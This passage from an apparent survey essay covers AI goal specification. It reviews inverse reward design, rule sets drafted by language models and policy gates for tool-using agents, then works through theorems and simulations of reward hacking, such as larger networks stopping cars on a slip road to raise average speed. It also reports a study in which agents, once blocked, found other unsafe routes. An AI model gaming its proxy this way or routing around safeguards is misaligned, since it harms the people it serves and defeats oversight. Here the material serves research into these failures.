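Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid a pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the designer more questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed a version that asks the designer to make the most informative comparisons between possible reward functions. It substantially outperformed the original in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead describes a method that lets designers write a separate objective for each environment and combines these objectives as evidence about one underlying goal.

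*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also starts from the premise that every proxy is imperfect, but it tries to limit the damage from a bad proxy without working out what the designer wanted. It studies methods that use a proxy when a trained model is answering, for example by generating several answers and returning the one the proxy scores highest. The paper proves that reward hacking is inevitable in its theoretical framework and introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that calibrates these methods to benefit from the proxy without over-optimising it.

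*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to inverse reward design in its definitions, since it treats the true reward as a random quantity unknown to the agent. It also assumes that, for any given true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. Similarly, Alice wrote her proxy without knowing that there would be lava.

### Why contracts have gaps

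Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give a more general reason to expect gaps in written objectives. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write a complete contract, one that covers every possible situation. Nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot enforce a term if they cannot check whether it was met. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same obstacles make misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

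People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a robot and a person are rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The robot knocks it over, because the vase does not affect its reward. The person walks around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

A rule against breaking vases would not be enough for a robot that carries boxes. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, people may not mind a broken vase, unless it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions.

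The economics of contracts also suggests that designers should sometimes weaken the reward for an objective they can measure well. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is much harder to measure. A weaker reward for speed could produce better driving overall.

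The argument is more convincing about the gaps in written goals than about the proposed remedy, which is to predict what people would condemn. That prediction is another proxy, and a system optimised to satisfy it may find actions that people would condemn only once they understood them.

### Replies from supporters of fixed rules

One reply is that inferred goals are hard to audit. Inverse reward design leaves investigators no single objective to inspect, unlike a rulebook with its written ranking. In the version that worked best, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled possible objectives and used the most pessimistic one separately at each step, so no single objective may explain the whole route. Engineers could record the sample, and Mindermann and colleagues' method can use simple, readable objectives in its questions to the designer. Both would help an investigator after an accident,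 but an outsider would still have no rule to check beforehand.

The inference also depends on assumptions. If objective A had been missing from the robot's list, the worst score for the short cut would have been −1, and the robot would have driven into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method cannot work well unless the list includes something close to the true objective. They also assume that objectives are weighted sums and that designers do not make systematic mistakes. The written goal is now provisional, but somebody still has to get the fixed list of possible goals right. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) judged that inverse reward design and similar methods were too difficult or costly for many uses and could not guarantee that a system had no specification problems.

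Planning for the worst case also requires a safe fallback. Alice's robot could take a familiar path over dirt, and Cruise's car could have stayed still. The A320 at Warsaw had no safe fallback, because deploying the reversers and keeping them locked were both risky. Treating the designers' goal as uncertain would not have shown which risk to take.

Finally, regulators need a text to enforce. They could hardly penalise a company for a car that inferred the wrong goal if nobody could establish the right one. The theory of incomplete contracts supports this point, since people leave out terms that a court could not verify. But a text does not guarantee a clear standard. Carlucci and colleagues point out that two recent texts on AI refer to loss of control without defining it precisely enough for consistent oversight: California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish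 safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Fixed rules and inferred goals can also work together. A law could require every car to stay still for a stopped school bus, whatever its software infers about the passengers' wishes. The software could plan cautiously where no law applies. Legislators and engineers could still revise the rule when it proved wrong, but the software could not reinterpret it while driving.

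## The case for rule theories drafted by language models

Fixed rules take a lot of work to write and keep revising, as XCON showed. Supporters of the fourth view want language models to do most of that work.

Rehan and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, proposed a design of this kind in April 2026. Experts state a goal and its governing principles in ordinary language, a *synthesiser* turns them into formal rules, and a *verification engine* accepts or rejects the rules. They have reported results only for the synthesiser.

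### From a goal to a set of rules

The synthesiser treats the goal as an effect and looks for causes that could bring it about. Logicians call this kind of backward reasoning *abduction*. There are four steps:

1. A language model breaks the goal down into candidate causes. If the goal is to respond correctly to a sudden obstacle, one cause might be that the driver brakes hard.
2. The model merges causes that overlap.
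3. It translates each remaining cause into first-order logic, following a fixed grammar, and briefly explains its translation.
4. It works out which causes are necessary for the goal and which combinations are sufficient.

The verification engine then checks whether a rule follows the grammar and refers only to things defined in the system, whether it contradicts the existing knowledge base, and whether it preserves the system's safety invariants. An automated solver would do the logical reasoning. Only rules that pass all three checks enter the knowledge base.

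Both parts sit on top of the group's earlier MAPE-K control loop, so called because it monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. The loop supervises an agent trained by reinforcement learning and checks for safety violations and for *distribution shift*, a change in conditions that makes the agent's training a poor guide. When it detects either, it uses logical rules to list possible explanations and a causal model to predict the effects of different changes, then selects a small change and retrains the agent. In the new design, the loop also reports the anomaly to the synthesiser, so one bad episode can change the rules as well as the agent.

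This would help only with problems that the monitor can recognise. A loop supervising Waymo's cars could have reported the first illegal pass of a school bus if its knowledge base already contained the school bus rule and its sensors had identified the bus.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Let T be the legal and safety principles, C a set of causes and G the goal. C is *sufficient* if

T, C ⊢ G

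which has the same form as Jackson's condition, with the principles as domain assumptions and the causes as the specification. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any member is removed. A set is *necessary* if the goal becomes unachievable once all its members are gone, and minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect.

Suppose a car can stop in time if its tyres grip and either its main brake or its backup brake works. The two minimal sufficient sets are grip with the main brake and grip with the backup brake. One minimal necessary set contains only grip, and the other contains both brakes, because the car can still stop in time if either brake fails but not if both do.

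The synthesiser finds the sufficient sets by testing single causes, then pairs, then larger combinations. It skips any combination that contains a set it has already found to be sufficient. Four causes have 15 possible combinations and six have 63. Each further cause roughly doubles the number, so the method needs short lists of causes.

Rehan and colleagues asked the language model to judge each combination in ordinary language, because they had observed that such models reason better that way. The formulas from the third step are meant only for the verification engine. The published necessary and sufficient sets are therefore a language model's judgments about what would achieve the goal. No solver deduced them, although the symbol ⊢ suggests logical deduction.

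### Would separate modules be easier to maintain?

The main practical argument for the design is that each goal has its own small set of rules, and each rule is linked to the goal and principles behind it. An engineer adding a requirement for merging could then edit the merging rules without changing the rest. If the law changed, the links would show which rules to review. XCON kept its rules in a single large rule base, without this separation.

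Modules make it easier to find where to make an edit, but the edit can still affect rules in other modules. Waymo's two conflicting aims for school buses, for example, would naturally go in different modules. The consistency check is supposed to find such conflicts, but it would have to compare rules across modules, and Rehan and colleagues list automated conflict detection as future work. They also did not test maintenance directly, for example by adding a requirement to a finished rule set and counting how many rules had to change.

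### Two driving scenarios

Rehan and colleagues tested the synthesiser on two goals, merging into heavy traffic and keeping a constant speed on a highway. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for every step. The legal principles came from an existing formalisation of German traffic rules, and the safety principles covered basic physics such as friction and braking distance. The researchers then had ChatGPT add more principles of both kinds, so GPT-4o mini judged the causes partly against principles written by another language model.

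| | Merging | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate causes | 8 | 8 |
| Causes after merging duplicates | 4 | 6 |
| Causes judged individually necessary | 2 | 3 |
| Minimal necessary sets | 4 | 3 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | 1 | 2 |

These were the four causes for merging:

1. The driver controls the vehicle and is aware of surrounding traffic.
2. The vehicle's speed allows safe merging and complies with the law on merging.
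3. There is enough distance to other vehicles, and nobody is overtaking on the right.
4. Traffic conditions allow merging without impeding the flow, and there are no sudden obstacles.

Each cause has two halves, so the model seems to have joined eight causes into four pairs without removing any duplicates. Being aware of traffic is different from controlling the car, and judging the two together does not show which one matters. The second and fourth causes also assume much of what they should explain. For example, an engineer learns little about how a car can merge safely from being told that its speed should allow safe merging.

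The model labelled only the first two causes individually necessary, yet each of the four then appears as a minimal necessary set with one member. The only sufficient set contains all four. Rehan and colleagues say that some causes become indispensable only in combination with others, but this cannot explain a necessary set with one member.

The model probably gave inconsistent answers to similar questions. The first test was whether leaving out a cause would break a legal or safety condition, and the second was whether the goal was still achievable. This difference is unlikely to explain the conflicting verdicts, because the legal principles require safe distances, so the third cause should have passed the first test too. A short program that compared the two lists of verdicts would catch the inconsistency. A syntax check could not, because the verdicts are not formulas, and neither could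 a check that compares new rules with the knowledge base.

The six causes of constant speed were driver control and attention, a speed between the legal minimum and maximum, enough friction, no obstacles, no sudden changes in traffic, and no emergencies that require sudden braking. Each of the two sufficient sets contains the first three causes plus either no obstacles or no sudden changes in traffic.

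The second set implies that an attentive driver with good tyres in steady traffic can keep a constant speed even if a tree has fallen across the lane. This seems to conflict with one of the pipeline's own safety principles, that a vehicle may collide if obstacles are present. Neither set rules out emergencies. Even all six causes together would not be sufficient for a constant speed, since a driver whose speed varies between 90 and 110 kilometres per hour may satisfy every one of them.

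The constant-speed results also seem to omit a necessary set. If the two sufficient sets are the only minimal ones, no sufficient set remains once the conditions of no obstacles and no sudden traffic changes are both dropped. That pair should therefore count as necessary, just like the two brakes. If the pair is left out because the goal would still be possible without it, though not guaranteed, then the necessity test is too weak for an engineer to use in working out what a guarantee requires.

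### What the published formulas mean

Rehan and colleagues print two of the translated rules. The arrow in each points from the conditions on the right to the conclusion on the left, and "sd" stands for safe distance. This is the translation of "Driver maintains control of the vehicle":

∀x (¬collide(x) ← sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ∧ ¬lane_change(x))

In words, the rule is that a vehicle does not collide if it has a safe distance in front and behind and is not changing lanes. Merging normally involves changing lanes, so the rule implies nothing about whether a merging vehicle will collide. The rule could apply to the constant-speed goal, which has a similar cause, but even there it equates control with keeping a distance. A car spinning on ice with no other vehicles nearby would meet all three conditions even though it is out of control.

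The other formula translates "Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely":

∀x (sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ← ¬dense(x))

The formula means that if traffic around a vehicle is not dense, the vehicle has a safe distance in front and behind. The original phrase describes a condition that the car should meet, but the formula makes that condition a consequence of light traffic. In Jackson's terms, a requirement on the car has become a domain assumption, which is false because drivers tailgate even on nearly empty roads. The formula also implies nothing about heavy traffic, where the car was supposed to merge.

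Together, the formulas entail that a car does not collide if it stays in its lane in light traffic. A car speeding towards the only other vehicle on the road would therefore count as safe, and a verifier using these rules could approve a controller that never brakes in light traffic.

Some translation errors are likely. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) counted 15 of 20 German traffic rules as correctly formalised by their best method. It matters more whether the proposed verification engine would detect the errors.

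### What the verification engine could catch

Both formulas look well formed, so a syntax check would probably accept them. A consistency check would also accept the first, because a rule whose conditions are not met cannot contradict anything. It would reject the second only if the knowledge base already described a vehicle with too little distance in light traffic.

A consistency check needs test cases as well as rules to detect the missing obstacle condition. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule that a car with an obstacle ahead does not keep a constant speed, and the synthesiser adds its second sufficient set as a rule. These two rules do not contradict each other. A solver would infer that obstacles never occur when an attentive driver has good friction, a legal speed and steady traffic. A contradiction appears only when somebody adds a concrete case with all those conditions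 and an obstacle.

A more basic problem is that the safety check could pass every new rule, including false ones. In first-order logic, adding a statement never makes an earlier conclusion unprovable. If the engine added each rule to the theory and checked that the safety invariants still followed, they always would. A rule that wrongly implied safety could even supply a proof that was missing before.

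To avoid this, the engine would need a separate model of how vehicles move, like the one in the braking example, and would have to test what happens when the car obeys the rule. Rehan and colleagues do not specify which design they have in mind. The second design would not work with either published formula, because neither specifies an action for the car.

Rehan and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's reasoning is not fully transparent, that the fixed list of regulations may not cover every situation, and that the output is very sensitive to the wording of the prompts. They suggest adding more rules, using several models and giving the model feedback. A newer model would probably avoid some of the errors above, but it would still need a checker that could find the rest.

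### Checking rules against tools and past behaviour

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes such checks further for customer-service agents. These agents are language models that act by calling *tools*, which are functions that, for example, look up an order or cancel a booking. The paper describes a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules for a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate blocks any call that breaks a rule. Each rule names the tools it covers, a condition from a fixed list, and the policy sentence it came from. A language model extracts the rules five times, the compiler keeps those that win a majority vote, and ordinary code does everything else.

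The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. This rule would pass a check for syntax or contradictions, because a rule can block every tool without contradicting anything. The compiler caught the error because its list of conditions records which tools can make each condition true.

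Similar structural defects affected 29 of the 79 rules that the model proposed for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a retailer. After the compiler repaired or rejected defective rules, merged duplicates and applied the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Rules compiled with a stronger frontier model still needed checks, because one of them would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

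A different kind of error appeared in a rule compiled from a telecoms policy. The policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", but the rule reversed this and blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. It passed the structural checks because it named a real tool and a condition that could change. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. The same condition worked well for another tool, which resumes a suspended phone line, so they could keep that part of the rule.

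A replay of this kind reveals rules that block too much, but not rules that block too little or are missing. It would not flag either of the published driving formulas, because neither forbids anything. Engineers could still use recorded drives to count how often each rule applies, which would show that the control rule never applies during a merge. They could also compare the distance rule's predictions with measured distances, where a single case of tailgating in light traffic would refute the rule.

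Yu and colleagues also show that checking rules one at a time is not enough. They wrote a file with two rules that each pass on their own, but each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. In modular rule sets, checking each module separately can likewise miss a conflict between modules.

### Fewer violations and finished tasks

The gate greatly reduced violations in simulated conversations, as measured by the share of changes to customer records that broke the policy:

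| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate, handwritten rules to avoid grading the compiled rules against themselves. The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate falls to 36.8 per cent. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiled rules did not cover.

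The airline agent also made only about a third as many changes with the gate, so some of the improvement could have come from doing less. A better measure is the share of conversations that succeeded without any violation, which rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent for the airline and from 41.0 to 47.8 per cent for the retailer. More than half of the conversations still failed or included a violation. The airline gain remains under the more lenient reading of the policy, but the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points.

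Other agents may cope less well with blocked actions. A survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, describes a study in which blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents found other unsafe routes to their goals. Dantas and colleagues stress that this is a single, unreplicated study.

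Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a language model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that use medical records. Earlier researchers had written formal rules by hand for only 23 of the 88. One program checks the drafts for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, and a second language model judges whether they match the policy's meaning. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, the resulting rules blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Measuring only how much a rule set blocks can therefore be misleading.

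This shows that the rules catch much more than the handwritten ones, but not that they catch the right things. A single rule against changing any record would have scored 100 per cent. The researchers did not measure how much useful work the agents could still do, and they warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often. Some of the blocking rules came from the earlier team's software rather than the written policy.

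### Rules from traffic law

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Potsdam group's subject. It used a language model to derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. The researchers divided the law into 310 provisions and had the model link each one to the situations it covers, using 227 standard labels for things such as road types, markings and weather. A provision applies only when all its labels match the scene. Because each requirement's scope is explicit, an engineer can look up which ones apply to a merge and see if none do.

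Jian and colleagues then used the requirements to monitor 20 automated driving systems at a competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. The monitor detected illegal manoeuvres across lane markings by 85 per cent of the systems, and failures to yield properly to others with priority, such as pedestrians and emergency vehicles, by more than half. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures do not show how often the systems break the law in ordinary driving. The researchers did not report how many violations the monitor missed.

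Some mistakes that would be dangerous in a controller are tolerable in a monitor, because an expert can dismiss a wrongly reported violation afterwards. A customer-service gate that wrongly blocks an agent's action usually leaves the customer's booking unchanged, and the agent can try something else. But a car halfway through a merge has no equally safe way to do nothing, so a rule that wrongly forbids it from finishing the manoeuvre can cause a crash.

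## When optimising a simplified objective does harm

The rules will leave out part of the goal, whether a person or a language model drafts them. Supporters of ranked rules and of proof hope to write an approximation of the goal that is good enough to optimise. People who treat every written goal as provisional doubt that optimising an approximation is safe. This is the first point on which the four views differ. Several theorems are relevant to it, though each addresses a slightly different question.

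### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy with the *true reward*, a score that fully expresses what people want. The pair is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

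where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. An unhackable proxy may still treat two policies as equal when people would prefer one of them, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

The definition does not depend on how training gets from π to π′. Training is hard to predict and often stops short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues ask only whether a change that increases the proxy reward could ever reduce the true reward.

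In one of their examples, a robot chooses which rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the proxy is the number of clean rooms. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

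### Three policies at a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a car repeatedly comes to a crossing where somebody is waiting. Its designers count how often it stops, because stops are easy to log. The numbers below for the true rewards are invented.

| Policy | True reward per crossing | Proxy: stops per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 10 | 1 |
| Always slow down | 6 | 0 |
| Always drive through at full speed | 0 | 0 |

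Among these three policies, the proxy is unhackable. It gives slowing down and driving through the same score, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

The car could also use a *stochastic* policy, which chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. A car that stops at 10 per cent of crossings and drives through the rest at full speed has a proxy score of 0.1 and a true reward of 1. A car that always slows down has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 6. Training that moved the car from always slowing down to this mixture would raise the proxy score and make crossings much more dangerous.

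A perfect optimiser would do no harm here, because always stopping is best on both measures. The danger lies in training that stops early.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same amount. Neither case is much use to a designer who wants a simpler objective.

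The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often each state and action occurs:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so on average, usually with less weight on later visits. The crossing has one state, so these counts are just the shares of crossings at which the car stops, slows or drives through:

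true reward = 10 · p_stop + 6 · p_slow

proxy = p_stop

For any policy that slows down at 10 per cent of crossings or more, moving 10 percentage points from slowing down to stopping (2 points) and driving through (8 points) raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.4. A shift a hundred times smaller also raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but by smaller amounts.

In general, policies with equal true reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, as do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two surfaces are not parallel, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and a small change to a stochastic policy can produce such a move. If they are parallel, either the two rewards always rise together, and so rank policies identically, or one rises whenever the other falls.

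With several states, the proof needs another step, because mixing action probabilities does not mix the visit counts in the same proportions. For example, tossing a coin once to choose between always going left and always going right along a corridor gives different visit counts from tossing it before every move. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to the action probabilities can still move the visit counts in every possible direction.

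Considering only good policies does not solve the problem. A car that stops at 95 per cent of crossings and slows at the rest has a true reward of 9.8. If it instead stops at 96 per cent and drives through the rest, the proxy improves but the true reward drops to 9.6. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within some fixed distance of the best, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

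But the definition of a hackable proxy treats a loss of 0.2 and a loss of 5 alike, although the larger loss matters far more. It also counts policies that training would hardly ever find. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee, so anyone who wants to optimise a simplified objective needs a more specific reason to think it safe.

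### Why finite sets are different

If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a simplified proxy that is unhackable and not trivial. To find one, Skalse and colleagues start with the true reward and gradually change it into its opposite. At some point the order of two policies has to flip, and just before it flips they tie. The reward at that point ranks the two policies equally without reversing the order of any others. With a continuous range of policies there is no such point, because some pairs are so close to a tie that the slightest change reverses them.

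*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. If the list contained only always stopping, always driving through and an even mixture of the two, any proxy would rank them in the true order, in the reverse order or as all equal, so no useful simplification would exist. The three policies in the table meet this condition because none is a mixture of the others.

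If a car always did the same thing in the same situation, and the number of situations and actions was finite, it would have a finite list of possible policies. An unhackable simplification would then exist, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the designers' proxy is one. To check, they would need the true reward, which they could not write down. Many training methods also try actions at random, so they use policies that are not on this list.

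### What a hard rule changes

In the crossing example, a rule against driving through at full speed would make the stop count safe to optimise. The car could then only stop or slow down, so its true reward would be 6 + 4 · p_stop, which rises with every extra stop.

This works because only two options are left. Suppose the car can also swerve around the pedestrian without slowing, which has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. A car that stops at 10 per cent of crossings and swerves at the rest scores 0.1 on the proxy and 2.8 on the true reward, while a car that always slows down scores 0 on the proxy and 6 on the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable again, although the rule has limited the damage, since the same mixture with driving through instead of swerving had a true reward of only 1.

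Whether the theorem covers such a rule depends on how the rule is described. The theorem requires a set of policies that contains an *open* set, roughly one where every action probability can move slightly up or down without leaving the set. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes in its proofs that every policy in an open set gives every action a nonzero probability. An outright ban fixes one probability at zero, so the theorem as stated does not apply. But if engineers describe the same car in an environment without the forbidden action, the theorem applies as long as at least two actions remain and the car can reach every remaining state. A softer limit, such as driving through at no more than 1 per cent of crossings, leaves an open set, so the theorem applies directly.

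Putting the rules in strict priority order instead of a weighted sum does not avoid the problem either. If engineers score policies by how badly they violate each rule on average, the score on the top rule is a reward function. Unless that score is the same for every policy or ranks all policies exactly as people would, it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to people. The priority order then ranks that pair the same way as the top rule, whatever the lower rules favour.

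Hard rules are still useful for closing loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers usually have to rewrite, from loopholes in the environment, where added constraints usually help. Swerving exploits a loophole that a rule could close. A reward that counts stops is flawed, and each new rule removes only one more way of exploiting it. The paper describes the boundary between the two kinds of problem as fuzzy, since rewards and constraints together define the task.

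### Leaving part of the goal out

Skalse and colleagues show that harm is possible, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it is certain. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits how much of these attributes the world can contain. If optimisation converges, the robot will have driven every attribute missing from the proxy to its minimum, because any resources used for that attribute could have increased one that the proxy includes.

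One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts may add up to at most 100. Suppose each amount starts at 4 and cannot fall below zero (these two numbers are invented), and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement:

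| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system improves matters while it has spare resources, then does harm by taking resources from the other two attributes. Someone who judged the proxy by the early results would think it was fine.

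The loss is modest here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the proxy can push utility below any level if an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough and if, roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The resource assumption matters because, without competition for resources, the robot could improve its proxy attributes and leave the others alone. Driving fits this assumption fairly well, since going faster often reduces clearance or comfort.

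One remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the list of unmentioned attributes is probably long and nobody has written it down. The other remedy is to let a person inspect the results at regular intervals and replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the table's example, the person would change the proxy to diversity and well-being once the spare resources ran out.

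Regular updates are not enough. A robot could do serious damage before the first inspection if it destroyed much of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain on the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only slightly between inspections. The proxy must also contain the attributes that currently matter most, and the robot must not interfere with the updates.

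This supports treating written goals as provisional, but only where mistakes build up slowly. If a fleet's driving gradually becomes less considerate, the company can revise the fleet's objective every month. But Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian within seconds, too quickly for anyone to revise its objective.

### Simulations from 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on this problem. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. For five of the proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline was sudden and came with a change in behaviour.

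In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge their cars into the motorway traffic, which slowed it a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the slip road did not reach their destinations.

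One of the four proxies that only gave the wrong weight to something they measured led to harm, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or only part of the area. The sample is small and the proxies were invented, but the results suggest that missing or substituted concepts are a bigger problem than badly chosen weights.

The glucose simulation is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues trained an insulin controller to minimise medical risk and treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Many doctors would still call it a success because it lowered the medical risk. A simulation can demonstrate reward hacking only relative to the objective the researchers labelled as true.

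Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. The results show that reward hacking can appear suddenly as systems improve, but the experiments used small networks in simplified worlds, so they don't measure how often today's systems hack their rewards.

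### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even after training had exploited them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turned this observation into a less strict definition of hackability. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

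Suppose human drivers stop at 50 per cent of crossings, slow down at 40 per cent and drive through at 10 per cent. Their average true reward is 7.4, and the correlation between stops and true reward is 0.84. The best policy under the proxy is to stop every time, which earns a true reward of 10. The proxy is therefore safe under this definition, although it is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

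Now suppose the car learns to stop, creep forward and stop again until it has scored five stops at one crossing, while the pedestrian waits in confusion. If this has a true reward of −2, the proxy is hackable under both definitions. The correlation is still 0.84, because human drivers never behave this way.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

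Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts depart from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things that were rare before. Here are two ways to increase stopping from 50 to 60 per cent:

| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
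| Stop 60%, slow 32%, drive through 8% | 0.04 | at least +0.34 | +0.52 |
| Stop 60%, slow 0%, drive through 40% | 1.32 | no worse than −1.59 | −1.40 |

Both policies score the same on the proxy. Only the one that stays close to human driving comes with a guarantee of improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations. Values closer to zero are better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

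| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close to the base policy | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with visit counts kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, health is the true reward and the proxy favours cheap treatment, which reverses Pan and colleagues' labels. The task also shows that small differences in actions can add up to harm. If the patient gets slightly less insulin each time, their glucose gradually drifts far outside the healthy range.

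These are good results, with two reservations. First, the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, and picking the best requires the true reward, although the visit-count method also worked over a fairly wide range of strengths. Second, engineers have to estimate the correlation from a sample of ordinary behaviour. If the sample contains no serious accidents, they cannot tell from it whether the proxy penalises such accidents.

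The newer definition does make positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method corrects a proxy so that it is no longer hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward, rather than a single one.

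Without such precautions, a small error can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy whose only error is a small reward for an intermediate step, worth a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything again, so it collects more by staying at the intermediate step forever. A robotaxi with a small reward for a full battery might similarly never leave the charger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a comparable example for language models, in which a reward that looks predictive during training makes outputs less acceptable once a model optimises it.

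### When the error is in the world model

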